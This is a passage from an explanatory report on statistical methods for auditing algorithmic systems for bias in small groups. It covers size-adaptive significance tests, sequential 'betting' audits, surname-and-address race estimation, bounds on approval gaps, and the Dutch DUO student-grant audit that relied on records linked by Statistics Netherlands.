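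The researchers then tested whether race and sex combined produced differences beyond their separate effects. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence of an extra effect (p < 0.001). When they treated only the speakers as independent, they couldn't detect one. The extra effect may be real, but 105 speakers weren't enough to establish it.

An auditor should therefore publish the original counts beside the pooled estimates. The pooled estimate of 16% is a reasonable guess if the subgroup is typical, but 4 errors in 10 cases is a good reason to look for more.

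### Tests that adapt to a group's size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* looks at each subgroup separately, without assuming that it resembles the others. The auditor counts how many people the system selected and rejected, both inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses an ordinary significance test based on the bell curve. If any count is smaller, it switches to a Bayesian test:

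1. Before looking at the data, treat every possible selection rate as equally plausible.
2. Update the plausible rates inside and outside the subgroup with the observed counts.
3. Draw thousands of pairs of rates from the updated distributions and calculate the gap for each pair.
4. Report a violation if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

The same calculation works for errors. For 4 errors out of 10, the middle 95% of plausible error rates runs from 17% to 69%. If the rate for everyone else is known to be 10%, the test reports a violation. Pooling gave an estimate of 16% from the same ten people because it assumed that subgroups are similar, whereas this test initially treated every rate as equally likely. With only ten records, these starting assumptions strongly affect the result.

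The result also depends on how many subgroups the auditor checks. If the auditor had checked 32 subgroups and used a Bonferroni correction, 4 errors out of 10 would no longer count as a violation.

As described earlier, some groups are too small for any result to count as a violation. Because this test checks for gaps in both directions, the minimum group size is somewhat larger than in the earlier figures. When the system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members instead of 29. In a group of ten, a violation requires at least six rejections when the system rejects 30% of people overall, and at least nine when it rejects half.

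The researchers tried the adaptive test on COMPAS and on US census income data, randomly splitting each data set into training and test records 20 times. They compared the test with a fixed rule that reports a violation whenever the gap exceeds 10 points. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed rule reported a violation in about half of the splits, while the adaptive test never did. In a large group in the income data, the adaptive test detected a gap too small for the fixed rule to report.

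This shows that the adaptive test is less sensitive to chance, but not that its results were right, since nobody knew the true gaps. A test that never reported violations in small groups would be equally consistent. The experiments also covered only selection rates, although the mathematics extends to error rates.

### Choosing each case from the results so far

Auditors often test a few cases, notice a weakness and then test more cases like it. This is sensible, but it invalidates an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the auditor fixed the sample in advance. An auditor who checks the p-value after every case and stops when it falls below 5% will eventually find a "significant" fault, even in a system that has none.

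Statisticians have long had methods for stopping a test early. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) traces them to Abraham Wald, who published his method in 1945. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) also lets the auditor decide after every result which subgroup to test next.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy in every sizeable subgroup. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a subgroup that looks weak, and bets that the system's accuracy there is 50%. The auditor then draws a case from that subgroup at random. An error multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59.

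If the true accuracy is 85%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.15 × 3.33 + 0.85 × 0.59 = 1. If the accuracy is higher, the stake tends to shrink. In both cases, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the auditor looks at the results or switches subgroups. An auditor whose stake reaches 20 can therefore stop and report a fault with the usual 5% false alarm rate. If the system gets five of ten cases wrong, the stake is multiplied by 29, which is enough to report a fault.

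After a set number of cases, 40 in the main experiments, the auditor also starts a second series of bets that the system meets the standard on the cases that now look hardest. If the stake from these bets reaches 20 first, the system passes. A pass means only that this auditor's search strategy didn't lead to a weak subgroup. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is evidence about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists.

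The method was tested on 448 difficult science questions, with simulated results in which the system was much worse at chemistry. A program acted as the auditor and used the text of the questions to learn which ones the system was likely to get wrong. It found the fault more often than auditors who followed a fixed plan, who often passed a faulty system. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could finish in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

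The second test used a language model that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The test compared the model's answers with people's for 28 types of information in each of 81 notes, or 2,268 answers in total. The model agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but only 58% for the worst type. With the standard set at 83% agreement, the adaptive auditor again did better than the fixed plans. It concentrated on the weakest types, although it started with no information about which they were.

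Large faults take few cases to detect, which helps explain how an audit can finish in about 20. An ordinary test needs only about 29 deteriorating patients per group to distinguish a 40% miss rate from a 10% one. The adaptive method helps mainly when the auditor doesn't know where to look.

It also saves the cost of judging answers, but that cost isn't the obstacle for every small group. An auditor of the hospital's chatbot could write thousands of prompts in Somali and pay reviewers to read only the most informative answers. For the alert tool, the hospital already knows which patients deteriorated, but it has only 20 records from group B, and selecting among them won't produce more.

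Zhou and colleagues also guaranteed their results only for subgroups that make up at least 5% of cases. Group B makes up 2% of the hospital's patients, so a fault affecting only group B wouldn't count as a failure under that setting. An auditor could lower the limit but would then have to search harder. The weak subgroups in both experiments were types of question or information, so neither experiment shows how well the method finds a group of people the system serves badly.

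### Guessing group labels from names and addresses

When records lack group labels, an auditor can estimate them. In the United States, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate a person's race or ethnicity.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. Someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 1,000 members of group B and 4 in every 1,000 members of group A. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group B and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for group A. The estimated probability that the person belongs to group B is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.6), or 27%.

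The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It can misclassify people who were adopted, changed their name when they married, or live where few others share their background. It works less well for Black Americans, who share many surnames with White Americans, than for groups with more distinctive names. Surnames also don't help identify people with disabilities.

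These errors can distort the measured gap in either direction. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from two areas and knows how many applicants in each area belong to each group, but not which ones:

| Area | Group B applicants | Group A applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 5 | 2 of 20 |
| Y | 5 | 75 | 48 of 80 |

An auditor could assign everyone to the larger group in their area. Group B's approval rate would then be 10% and group A's 60%, a gap of 50 points. The auditor could instead split each person between the groups according to their area's shares, so that each person in area X counts as three-quarters group B and one-quarter group A. The rates would then be 22.5% for group B and 56.9% for group A, a gap of about 34 points.

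The second method assumes that the lender approved both groups at the same rate within each area. Its estimate would be the same even if the lender had rejected every group B applicant in area Y while approving most of their neighbours.

### Calculating the range of possible gaps

An auditor can avoid guessing by calculating the largest and smallest gaps that fit the figures. In the most favourable case for group B, its applicants received both approvals in area X and 5 of the 48 in area Y. Group B would then have 7 approvals from 20 applicants (35%), and group A would have the other 43 from 80 applicants (53.75%).

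In the least favourable case, nobody from group B was approved, and group A's rate was 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The true gap is therefore between 18.75 and 62.5 percentage points. The auditor can be certain that group B had a lower approval rate, even though no one has linked any applicant's group to a decision. The figures don't show why the rates differ.

This certainty depends on the counts describing the actual applicants, which census figures may not do.

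The range is narrow only when the groups mostly live in different areas or the approval rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose every area has 98 applicants from group A and 2 from group B, and the lender approves half of the applicants in each area. The lender could have approved both group B applicants in every area or neither, so even with records from a hundred such areas, group B's approval rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Bounds are therefore least useful for a small group spread thinly across a large population.

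Ramineni and colleagues, whose methods for joining a bank's records to a census were described earlier, also tested bounds on the gap. They used three yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether the person has high savings, works in a certain type of job and belongs to a certain ethnic group. The bank's records show how the first two facts are related, and the census shows how the last two are. These known figures determine how common each of the eight possible combinations is, except for two quantities that can still vary. Ramineni and colleagues tried 100 values of each quantity, which gave up to 10,000 possible populations, and calculated the gap for every one.

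Ramineni and colleagues repeated this in 25,000 simulated audits, most of which had some mismatch between the two sources. The range of possible gaps always contained the true gap, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. They also suggest using the average of all the possible gaps as a single estimate. Across the simulations, the errors in this estimate averaged almost zero, but their standard deviation was 15 points, so the estimate could easily mislead an auditor in a single audit.

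The answer was clearer in the census data on incomes, where every possible impact ratio between the sexes was below 0.8. An auditor could therefore have established that the model failed the four-fifths rule without knowing anyone's sex. The method has so far worked only with three yes-or-no facts, and the calculation grows exponentially as more are added.

### Asking a statistics office to link the records

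In some countries, the national statistics office has records of where almost everyone was born. It can match an organisation's records to its own and return only totals for each group, so the organisation never learns any individual's background. An audit of Dutch student grants shows how useful these totals can be.

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a simple formula to decide which students to check for misuse. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that the formula gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education, or registered at an address close to their parents' home. DUO staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate, which could lead to a home visit.

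The formula didn't use ethnicity or migration background. But in 2023, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in misuse cases had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms. This was a strong warning sign, but people who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample of those DUO checked.

The consultancy PwC then looked for bias using migration statistics for postcodes, but couldn't establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that there were no hard figures on students' backgrounds at that point, only estimates based on surnames and similar evidence.

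In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing figures. DUO had sent it records of more than 300,000 students from five different years, and Statistics Netherlands matched them to the students' and their parents' countries of birth. It returned totals for 1,401 groups, such as students of a certain age in a certain type of education. To protect privacy, it rounded the totals to the nearest ten and gave figures only for groups of more than ten people.

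Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that in 2014 the formula rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse. These figures cover everyone receiving the grant on a particular day, so they have no sampling error.

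The staff's choices added more to the gap than the formula did. Among students whom the formula had rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. An audit of the formula alone would have missed this. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, and noted that the working instructions, which for example excluded student houses from home visits, could have had the same effect.

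According to *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024), a memo from the education ministry's student finance department (Hoger Onderwijs en Studiefinanciering), the linked figures gave the impression of an even stronger bias than PwC's study had suggested, although the two methods aren't directly comparable. The government had already apologised in March 2024, and it later announced €61 million in compensation.

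#### What linkage can't supply

The linked data couldn't show whether students from some backgrounds misused the grant more often. In 2014, 86.3% of the students DUO found to have misused it had a non-European background, but DUO had checked that group far more often. A large enough random sample of students would have shown whether misuse rates differed, but the one DUO drew that year was too small.

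Labels from a statistics office also cover only the groups the office records. Statistics Netherlands doesn't identify people whose grandparents were migrants, so the audit counted them as Dutch. If DUO treated them worse too, the gap between students with and without a migrant family history could have been larger than the audit measured.

Rounding counts can make shares imprecise when the groups are small. In 2019, staff selected about 40 students whom the formula had placed in an "unknown risk" category, and about 30 of them had a non-European background. The published share is 75%, but because both counts are rounded to the nearest ten, the true share could be from 57% to 97%.

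#### Searching for unequal treatment without any labels

Holstege and colleagues used the student data to test a method that needs no group labels. A program divides the students into clusters with similar characteristics, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most. It then checks whether the cluster with the most high-risk ratings differs significantly from everyone else, using only students who were left out when the clusters were formed.

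The cluster the program found contained more students in vocational education, living near their parents, and aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The linked statistics confirmed that, by affecting such students, the formula disproportionately affected people with a non-European background. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The formula scored students on education, age and distance from their parents, and the program used the same kinds of information to look for clusters, so it was likely to rediscover the formula's rules. Without the linked statistics, an auditor would have known that the formula singled out certain vocational students, but not that many of them came from migrant families.

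Clustering can therefore suggest which groups to ask a statistics office about. The auditor could do this before a system is in use by running the system on past cases and sending the results to the office for linkage. DUO had used its formula for more than ten years before anyone obtained the linked figures.

A statistics office could also combine hospitals' results without the hospitals seeing each other's patient records, if the law allowed them to send it the data. The 200 hospitals in the earlier example would together have about 200 deteriorating patients from group B. A tool that missed 10% of them would miss about 20, which is enough to publish under the Dutch rule. Because of the rounding, a published count of 20 would mean a miss rate between 7.5% and 12%, before allowing for sampling error.
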